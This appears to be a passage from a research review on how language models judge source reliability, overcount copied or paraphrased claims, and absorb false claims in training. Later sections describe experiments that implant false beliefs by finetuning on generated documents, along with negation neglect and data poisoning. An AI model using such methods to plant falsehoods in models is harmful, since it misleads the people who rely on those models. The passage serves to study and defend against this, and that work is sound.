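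Claude and Gemma responded to the stated record, while GPT and Qwen hardly did. As with retrieved documents, some deference is reasonable. Suppose a question has four options, and the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. Its choice should multiply the odds on that option by

3*r* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.9, the odds rise 27-fold. A model that was 80% sure of another answer, and considered the remaining three equally likely, should then give the source's answer a probability of 66% and switch, but a model that was 99% sure should give it only 8% and keep its original answer. GPT's low adoption rate could therefore come from high confidence in its own answers or from giving the source too little weight, and we can't tell which from the adoption rates alone. Qwen's figures are easier to judge, because the odds should fall by a quarter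 if *r* is 0.2, yet Qwen followed that source as often as the accurate one.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to small open-weight models. A source's choice should have no effect at *r* = 0.25, where the source is guessing, and should count against the chosen option below that. But the two models they tested this way, from the Qwen and Gemma families, moved substantially toward the source's answer even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time or never. They moved away from an option when told outright that it was not the answer. Hints attributed to the user's friend and the user's dog had nearly the same average effect, though a professor's hint had a larger one. A warning not to trust the source weakened its influence without removing it.

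Large recent models can weigh a source's reliability when the prompt states it, but they vary widely in how far they defer. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, when a source described as trustworthy disagreed with the model, Sonnet 5 switched to the source's answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 did so 27% of the time. The source was right in half of these cases, so deferring almost always and deferring rarely both lead to errors. Prompts designed to make models defer less to users also made them defer less to trustworthy sources. Developers who make a model more resistant to weak sources may therefore also make it reject some good ones.

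### Which claims a record supports

In all of these multiple-choice tests, the model already had its own answer. Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026) instead used claims about an invented village. Two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. In a log of 20 weeks, one had been right 18 times and the other 10, no better than a coin toss. One of them, or nobody, then endorsed an explanation for a local event, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely the explanation was to be true. For instance, the explanation for a recurring summer fever might be goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground.

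All six models used the log to judge new river forecasts, rating those from the better forecaster 15 to 41 points higher. Five of the six also rated that forecaster's natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher, but the log made a difference of less than 6 points for spiritual explanations. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly applied the log to either kind of explanation.

This could have been because the models gave spiritual claims almost no chance to begin with, so Guan repeated the test with the models playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. Spiritual claims that nobody endorsed now scored between 26 and 63, which left plenty of room for an endorsement to raise them. The record still counted for more with natural explanations in four of the five models, but the difference disappeared in Qwen.

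Trust also depended on how the forecaster explained the method. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the forecaster's record did less to raise every model's trust in their natural explanations, even though the log was the same. GPT-5's preference for the better forecaster on these explanations fell from 11.5 points to slightly below zero.

It makes sense to count a source's record only on related subjects, which a single reliability score for a whole website can't do. It is less clear whether the models drew the limit in the right place. Being good at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever, so the 30-point gain for the claim about the goat pens may be too large. Models might likewise give a website with a good record on one subject too much credit for an uncontested claim on another.

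### One source and several

These experiments differ in how many sources addressed the claim, and in whether anything contradicted it:

| Test | Sources addressing the claim | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Lone documents in the SMeL Test | One | Nothing |
| Summaries in the SMeL Test | One, beside a better source on the same subject | Nothing |
| Conflicting documents in the SMeL Test | Two | The better source |
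| Statistical reviews by Pradhan and Goley | One | Only the model's knowledge of statistics |
| Message threads by Pradhan and Goley | Four | The other three sources |
| News sites, by Ashkinaze and colleagues | One | Usually the model's earlier answer |
| False medical advice | One | Whatever medicine the model knew |
| Stated accuracy | One | The model's own answer |
| Natural explanations in Guan's village | One | Nothing |

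In Pradhan and Goley's most striking result, models preferred the analyst even though three sources contradicted the analyst's claim, so contradiction offers limited protection against a source that sounds rigorous. Because that claim was contested, the result is only indirect evidence about how models treat lone claims.

Premise 2 rests mainly on the SMeL Test's single-document cases, where nearly every model repeated claims from sources it could recognise as poor. Guan's village scenario also had one source and no contradiction, but most models adjusted their trust in the source. The results probably differ because Guan's prompts described the source's record and asked for a probability, while the SMeL prompts asked only for an answer and left the model to infer reliability from an address and a writing style. Web pages that a chatbot finds also seldom come with a record of their author's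 past accuracy.

The SMeL results come from models released by mid-2025. Shapira and colleagues tested much newer models, but only on questions that they could already answer or at least attempt. Neither study tested whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would repeat an agency's budget from a fan-fiction story.

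## Repetition and independent confirmation

A search often returns several pages that make the same claim. How far their agreement confirms the claim depends on where each page got it. Ten newspapers that each send a reporter to a fire give readers ten separate accounts of it. If they all print one news agency's story instead, readers have only one account, and any mistake in it about the address appears in every paper.

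Copying of this kind is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and the software could not detect copies that a language model had reworded. They sorted 150 of the matching pairs with an AI assistant's help. Of these, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material and 27 were false matches.

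### What agreement is worth

Suppose a source is three times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and a reader starts at even odds. One source brings the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Three independent sources bring them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If two of the three copied the other, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 0.75, and more copies would not change either figure.

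Two sources are independent in this sense if, once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one made it doesn't change how likely the other is to make it. Sites that never copied each other can still be dependent, because they relied on the same press release or agreed on a story beforehand. A copy can add evidence if the copier checks the claim first. If an editor reprints 60% of true stories and 30% of false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that the story is true. A website that automatically republishes everything adds no evidence.

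Agreement between independent sources is the strongest evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose two sources independently name a band's first singer, each is right half the time, and their errors spread evenly over ten wrong names. Both will be right in 25% of cases, and both will give the same wrong name in only 2.5%, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time. If one copied the other, the answer they share is right only 50% of the time.

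Many sources are neither fully independent nor mere copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source when each report alone is right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between one report being right and another being right. The last column applies their values to a reader who starts undecided:

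| Dependence | Number of independent reports the three are worth | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of further reports. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, Shao and colleagues cite a formula for how many independent sources *k* dependent ones are worth:

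*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and however many sources there are, they can't be worth more than two. This limit also applies to asking several chatbots the same question. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that systems that share a model family or a document collection may provide much less independent information than the number of answers suggests.

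Copies of a claim do not make the lack of contradiction stronger evidence for it either, because a site that reprints claims without checking them would not have published a refutation even if the claim were false.

### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models distinguish repetition from new support. The study's dataset, GroupQA, holds 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from the web that argue for either side. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all opposed its initial answer. They were either distinct passages or paraphrases of a single one, which another language model had written. The table gives the share of answers that changed and, for those that did, the average number of passages it took:

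| Model | Distinct: answers changed | Distinct: passages needed | Paraphrased: answers changed | Paraphrased: passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, although each change took more passages on average. A model unaffected by repetition would change its answer at the first paraphrase or not at all, so it would average one passage per change. Every model averaged well above that, so later paraphrases changed some answers.

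It is less certain that repetition influences models more than diversity does. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA received the lowest of three ratings for strength of evidence, so a second distinct passage may often have been vague or only partly relevant, while paraphrases of a clear passage would stay clear and relevant. Differences in text quality could therefore explain some of the gap.

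Naphade also ran tests that began with one passage on each side of the question. The models then changed their answers substantially less often, and needed more passages before they did. In Llama, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster than distinct passages did, although in smaller models the paraphrases sometimes still had a stronger effect. When asked, the models detected about 90% of the conflicts. Contradiction may therefore make a model less responsive to repetition. But each model also started with a passage that supported its initial answer, which gave it a separate reason to keep that answer.

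A user can't reliably find out about these influences by asking the model. When asked which passage's removal would change its answer most, Llama named the right one for only 26% of the questions.

### Repetition by less credible sources

GroupQA leaves out web addresses and publication dates, so it can't show whether a good source outweighs a repetitive one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open-weight models. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or product, such as someone's nationality. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources.

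Every model preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while a person's academic title made little difference.

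Repeating the table from the less credible source could reverse these preferences, even though the repeated table added no new information. A prompt telling models to assess each source's credibility weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. In another test, without repetition, models could reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most gave that reply a probability below one half, although they had no way to determine which table was right.

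Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to keep the original model's preferences whether or not a table appeared more than once. Combined with the credibility prompt, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preferences, even for kinds of source that were not in the training data. The method makes a model follow its own ranking of sources more consistently, which helps only if the ranking is sound. A friend may be a better source on someone's nationality than a newspaper. A false claim can also reach higher-ranked sources as it spreads, as when a journal article cited a fictitious disease.

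### Copies of an uncontested claim

Both studies used contested questions. In GroupQA the passages opposed the model's own answer, and in *Whose Facts Win?* one table contradicted the other. Applying their results to a claim that has spread from site to site unopposed is therefore an inference. If repetition can outweigh a model's initial answer or a more credible source, it should also raise the model's confidence in a claim that nothing opposes. And if contradiction weakens the effect of repetition, as Naphade's results suggest, repetition should have its full effect when a claim is uncontested.

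Metales and colleagues tested part of this inference directly. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed reports of them to invented outlets, so neither the model's memory nor another document contradicted the claims. The models had to judge each claim true or false. Without a report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted these shares:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
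|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's rate could hardly rise because it accepted nearly every claim after a single unopposed report. Removing copies would therefore do little to protect a model like Flash. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since nothing in the prompts distinguished them.

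Forcing models to choose between true and false explains some of the high figures but not the effect of copying. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro called 11% of the false claims true after one report and 59% after three copies. For phi4, the share rose from 33% to 96%.

The number of outlets also affected whether models accepted a claim. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to differences in wording. Different wording is a reasonable sign of separate reporting, but a poor one when software can reword an article in seconds.

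A note that the reports shared a source should have returned the models' belief in a claim to its level after one report. The note had no effect on the small models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, so labelling copies could make a model reject accurate news that began with a single reporter.

### Recognising a shared origin

Newer models are better at recognising shared origins, but they don't always apply that knowledge. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical claims, such as that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, with supporting evidence from a clinical trial. They then added either a later paper on the same trial or a report of a separate trial. When asked directly which addition was independent, GPT-5.5 chose correctly every time for all three treatments in the main test. In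 separate sessions, when it weighed the evidence, it marked the later paper on the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts.

GPT-5.5 treated exact repeats as duplicates, so it made the error only with new papers that drew on an earlier trial. In tests on two further treatments, an instruction to group the evidence by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trials. Five treatments are too few to estimate how often the error occurs in practice, but in these tests the model overcounted support for claims that nothing in its documents contradicted.

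Models can respond much more to independent reports than to repeated ones when the prompt states where each report came from. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with invented disputes. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same report changed them by 5.7. Basing the second speaker's report on a separate observation changed them by 58.7. But *LaunderBench* (2026) found that while some models traced reports perfectly, others treated passed-on reports as first-hand testimony.

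Telling a model to count each source only once can make its answers more or less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another. When the reports from each source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. That is almost as much error as the rule would add to perfect answers, so their answers without it must have been nearly perfect. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when each source's later reports added no information. Search results rarely show how much one page depends on another, so a chatbot has to estimate this before it can decide how much to discount repeated claims.

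Counting pages is a poor substitute for that estimate. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepted any claim with three reports. It accepted every false claim that had spread by copying but only 25% of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports. It worked better to remove detected copies before a model judged the evidence. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims when copies were left in. Removing them lowered this to 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones, and lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Removing copies does not help when sources agree on a false claim and write it up separately, because neither text was copied from the other.

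## Claims that nothing contradicts in the training data

When a search returns two pages that disagree, a model can compare them because both are in its input. It can't do this in training, because it processes the text in small batches. A false claim and its refutation may be millions of documents apart, and they interact only through the changes each makes to the weights.

Training also has no separate step for checking whether a text is true. The adjustments to the weights serve only to reduce the *loss*, which is −ln *p* if the model gave a probability of *p* to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 60 of 100 documents give 1901 as the year a village library opened, and 40 give 1911. If a model gives 1901 a probability of *p* and 1911 the rest, its average loss on the date is

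−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

If 60 of 100 documents give the year as 1901 and 40 give 1911, a model's average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when it assigns 1901 a probability of 0.6. Assigning 1901 a probability of 0.9 would raise the loss to 0.98, even if 1901 was the right year. If all 100 documents give 1911, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 1911 a probability of 1, whatever the true date.

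A model may still learn to favour true claims, because people may repeat the right answer more often than any one wrong answer, and true statements may be easier to predict from one another. False statements may also tend to appear together, or come from sources that other documents show to be unreliable. But all these patterns require other text related to the claim or its source, and there may be very little of that text for an obscure, uncontested claim.

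### Clues from neighbouring text

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that false statements cluster. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels are an imperfect measure of falsehood, because annotations of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and the article may be wrong.

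If false statements cluster, a model can lower its loss by tracking how accurate a passage has been so far. Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model and pairs of facts that were either both right or both random. The model memorised the facts quickly, but only much later developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones. Context also affected Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, which assigned the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones.

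In the small model, the signal came from comparing a statement with what the model had memorised about the same subject. The experiment defined "truth" as the answer that appeared most often in the training data, so a claim that nothing in the data contradicts counts as true. Other statements on the same page might still be evidence against the claim if they contradict better-known facts, but many false claims appear on pages that are otherwise accurate.

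Models can also learn to absorb more from reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented two sources and marked each one's statements with a different random string of letters. Other training examples always agreed with the first source and never with the second. When the model then trained on new statements from both, it absorbed more from the first. The difference was small, and the model could learn it only because the other examples had shown whether each source was right. The model also did not reliably absorb less from unknown sources. In one test it absorbed more from a source it had not seen before than from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

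### Random errors and consistent ones

True statements may also have an advantage because they follow rules. A model can answer many multiplication problems by learning how to multiply, but it has to memorise random wrong answers one at a time. A false rule applied consistently might be as easy to learn as the true one. If so, training should filter out random errors and leave consistent ones.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the right answer's share of the probability:

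share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, which means no preference. The usual method compares the right answer with only one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong answers, the right answer is ten times as likely as each wrong one, although the model has no overall preference for it.

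| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Share against one false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, while the usual pairwise comparison gave 87.4% for the same model. Smaller models also gave probability to answers that never appeared in their training data, so their low scores do not show that they preferred errors. In a related test with no false rule in the data, the right answer's share was 99.7% in the largest model and 64.1% in the smallest.

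The models favored the right answer 43.5% to 48.8% of the time when the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. When the answers were equally long, the results were closer to 50%, so the models showed no clear preference.

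One exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The largest model favored the right answer over this rule's answer 55.6% of the time, so training partly filtered out one consistent error. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

The paper's title refers to the idea that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but the experiments do not establish this. Krestnikov designed two of them to test the idea and later reclassified both as negative controls, which show how large an effect a measurement can produce when the supposed cause is absent:

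- **Several false rules.** Going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. Its share of the total probability hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only divided the probability of the wrong answers.
- **More complicated false rules.** Krestnikov made a single rule harder to store by increasing the number of constants in it from 1 to 64. Against the one wrong answer in the data, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against all the wrong answers that the rule could give, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

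Predictability mattered more than complexity. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. It fell to about 44% when a digit in the problem determined, in a learnable way, which wrong answer appeared. Even then, the right answer was more probable than that wrong answer.

### A falsehood with no rival

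In these experiments, wrong answers always competed with right ones, so the results do not directly show how a model learns a falsehood that nothing contradicts. With equal numbers of right answers and consistent wrong ones, the models had almost no preference. When the consistent wrong answers made up 60% of the data, the model preferred them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred them in 90%. When the data contained only right answers, the largest model gave them nearly all the probability. It is reasonable to infer that a consistent falsehood would also receive nearly all the probability if it were the only answer in the data, though Krestnikov did not test this.

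This inference is strongest for arbitrary details such as names and dates. No general rule determines who won an obscure contest, whereas a single wrong multiplication answer among thousands of correct ones would conflict with the general rule for multiplication even if no document contradicted it directly. Krestnikov does not claim that commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more varied text, would behave in the same way. Research on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, covers coordinated and consistent falsehoods like those that Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter.

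### How often a claim appears

A model also has to learn a false claim well enough to recall it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how recall depends on repetition by testing OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

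A fact's frequency in the training data is less useful for predicting whether the model will recall that particular fact. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which predicted recall correctly 82% of the time. The model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so guessing that it always would is nearly as accurate. A claim therefore doesn't need to appear in 108 documents for a model to learn it. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in one language, because they were common in English. The study covers one model and shows a correlation, so frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

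Larger models need less repetition. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and used software to check the references. They scored recall from 0 to 1 and fitted this formula:

quality = σ(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and publication count together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models. Near the middle of the range, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while making a Llama model ten times larger raised it by about 0.22.

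A model may never learn a claim that appears only once, and obscure false claims are therefore less likely to end up in its weights. But repetition helps a model learn false claims as well as true ones, and if larger models can recall rarer material, they should also learn more obscure falsehoods. Neither study tested false claims, so this too is an inference. Their measures of frequency also ignore what each document says about a fact, so a page denying that Lyon is the capital of France would add one to the count for France and Lyon.

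### Denials that models fail to learn

A denial can have nearly the same effect as an endorsement. In 2026, researchers reported an effect they call *negation neglect*. They invented six false claims, for instance that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that presented each one as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false. After training Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on the documents, they measured belief with 50 questions per claim:

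| Further training | Average belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents that present the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |

The warnings barely reduced belief, even when the researchers also placed one before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Specific corrections, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief considerably more, but only to about 40%. A smaller Qwen model also came to believe claims that the documents labelled as fiction or gave a 3% chance of being true.

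The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers put the same documents in its input instead of training on them, belief was only 15.3%. Documents that placed the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", also worked much better. After training on these, belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, which said that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill a gap after his name.

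The researchers attribute negation neglect to a bias in how models learn. They trained a model on documents with repeated warnings that a claim was false, while also training it to deny the claim in conversation. The model learned both the documents and the denials. When the researchers removed the examples of denial and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim quickly returned. The model could therefore learn the documents without believing the claim, but further training on them moved it away from that state.

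These results suggest that adding contradictions to the training data does not fully solve the problem. The warnings contradicted the claims, yet the model believed them almost as often as it did without the warnings. The share of false claims that the training data contradicts therefore overstates how well training protects the model. A fact-check that repeats a rumour at length and rates it false only at the end could strengthen the rumour if it enters the training data. Writers who want to prevent this have reason to deny the claim in the sentence that mentions it and to state what actually happened.

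Ordinary training is also less dangerous than the experiments suggest. Each model read many documents about a single claim in a short time, whereas a company's training data contain only a few such documents among a vast amount of other text. Some forms of denial may also work better than others. In an informal follow-up, gabeorosan found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author or having a credible expert deny the claim significantly reduced belief.

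### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

A model may repeat a false claim that it learned in training without relying on it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined this in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents that consistently treated a false claim as true, one claim at a time, and tested 24 claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What it contradicts |
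|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
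| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers tested whether the models used the claims in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally applied the false claims, except for some of the egregious ones. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the prompt stated that the model had trained on something false, or when a second model argued against the claim over several turns. Extra reasoning time made little difference.

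Egregious claims were less stable. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's prior knowledge had not stopped it from learning the false law, but it could still use that knowledge when the task called for criticism.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside a smaller Llama model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, including other implanted false claims. The classifiers detected most of the false claims, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found nothing that distinguished the missed claims from real knowledge, although a different method might find a difference.

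The claims about later events come closest to being uncontested, and the models believed them deeply. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of contradiction, because these claims were also plausible from the start. The researchers had chosen surprising real events and written false versions in which those events did not happen, so the model often rated the false version as more likely before any training. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the model gave a false claim beforehand predicted much of the later success, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. A model can therefore come to believe a plausible falsehood even when some of the training data contradict it, as happened with three of the five claims about earlier events.

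*Believe It or Not* found that the apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Models believed the claims about equally whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. This supports premise 2 for training as well as retrieval, at least when many documents agree.

The trade-off between resisting false claims and accepting true corrections applies to training too. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that, to a model, an accurate update that contradicts what it has learned looks the same as a false one.

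### Answers and decisions

A falsehood may have little effect on a model's decisions even when the model gives a false answer to every direct question about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They trained matching models on the true statements to separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of extra training.

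The researchers then tested the models in a game. Eight cards each named a city, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four of the cards, and a fixed rule chose the card that best matched its answers. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, false training led the rule to choose that capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The rule could correct one wrong answer, which partly explains the gap, but false choices still increased when the researchers removed this correction.

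Training on false claims also caused errors that had no obvious connection to those claims. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game was 26.4 points lower than after truthful training, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Some of its answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and applying the rule to such a mixture can produce a third city. A model could also choose the false capital while still giving the true one when asked directly. After a smaller amount of false training, one model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 choices, and 26 of these concerned countries whose capital it still named correctly.

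How a model learns a fact may affect whether it can use the fact or only state it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on repetitions of one sentence learned to recall a fact, but their accuracy dropped sharply on questions that required them to apply it. Training on restatements, questions and consequences narrowed the drop to 3 or 4 points. This may explain why the models in *Believe It or Not*, which were trained on varied documents, used their false beliefs more widely than the models in the game did. If so, a false claim that websites copy word for word may affect a model's answers more than its decisions.

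Correcting a model's answer does not always correct the decisions that depend on it. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on data in which false statements had replaced the true ones, then trained them on the truth. The models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models without the false training reached 88.4% after the same correction. The corrected models seldom chose the false capital, so there is little sign that they still believed the falsehood. They seem instead to have lost the ability to answer the game's questions. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Both results come from small experiments.

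Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real-world falsehood. In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists during the bushfires in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8.

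The wording of the posts had an effect separate from that of the number. When the researchers wrote passages with the correct figure of 24 but called the cases "arrests for arson", the models asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of their answers. When the passages gave the figure as 183 but described charges, the models often repeated the number but never asserted arson arrests.

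## Confidence on topics with little coverage

Low confidence could warn users that a model has learned little about a subject. Premise 3 is that confidence falls too little on such subjects. Researchers test this by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on common and rare subjects. They use indirect measures of coverage, such as the rarity of a disease, the popularity of a product or the amount of text in a language.

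Most studies measure a model's confidence using either the number it outputs when prompted to rate its confidence or the probabilities of the words in its answer. The two measures can differ sharply for the same answer.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can fail in two separate ways, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the same ten questions, five on familiar subjects and five on obscure ones. Both get all five familiar questions right but only one of the obscure ones.

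| | Five familiar questions | Five obscure questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 | 1 | | |
| Model A's confidence in each answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B's confidence in each answer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

To find the expected calibration error, or ECE, researchers sort the answers into bands of similar confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers. All of Model A's answers fall in one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two bands:

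0.5 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.85| = 0.35

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence and ½ if the two are equal. For Model A, every pair is a tie, which gives 12 out of 24, or 0.50. For Model B, the five familiar answers have higher confidence than all four wrong ones, and the right obscure answer ties with the wrong ones. That gives 22 out of 24, or 0.92.

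Model A is perfectly calibrated over the ten answers as a whole, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which ones to trust. That confidence is 40 points too low on familiar subjects and 40 points too high on obscure ones, and the errors cancel out. A test that pools familiar and obscure subjects can therefore miss the failure that premise 3 describes.

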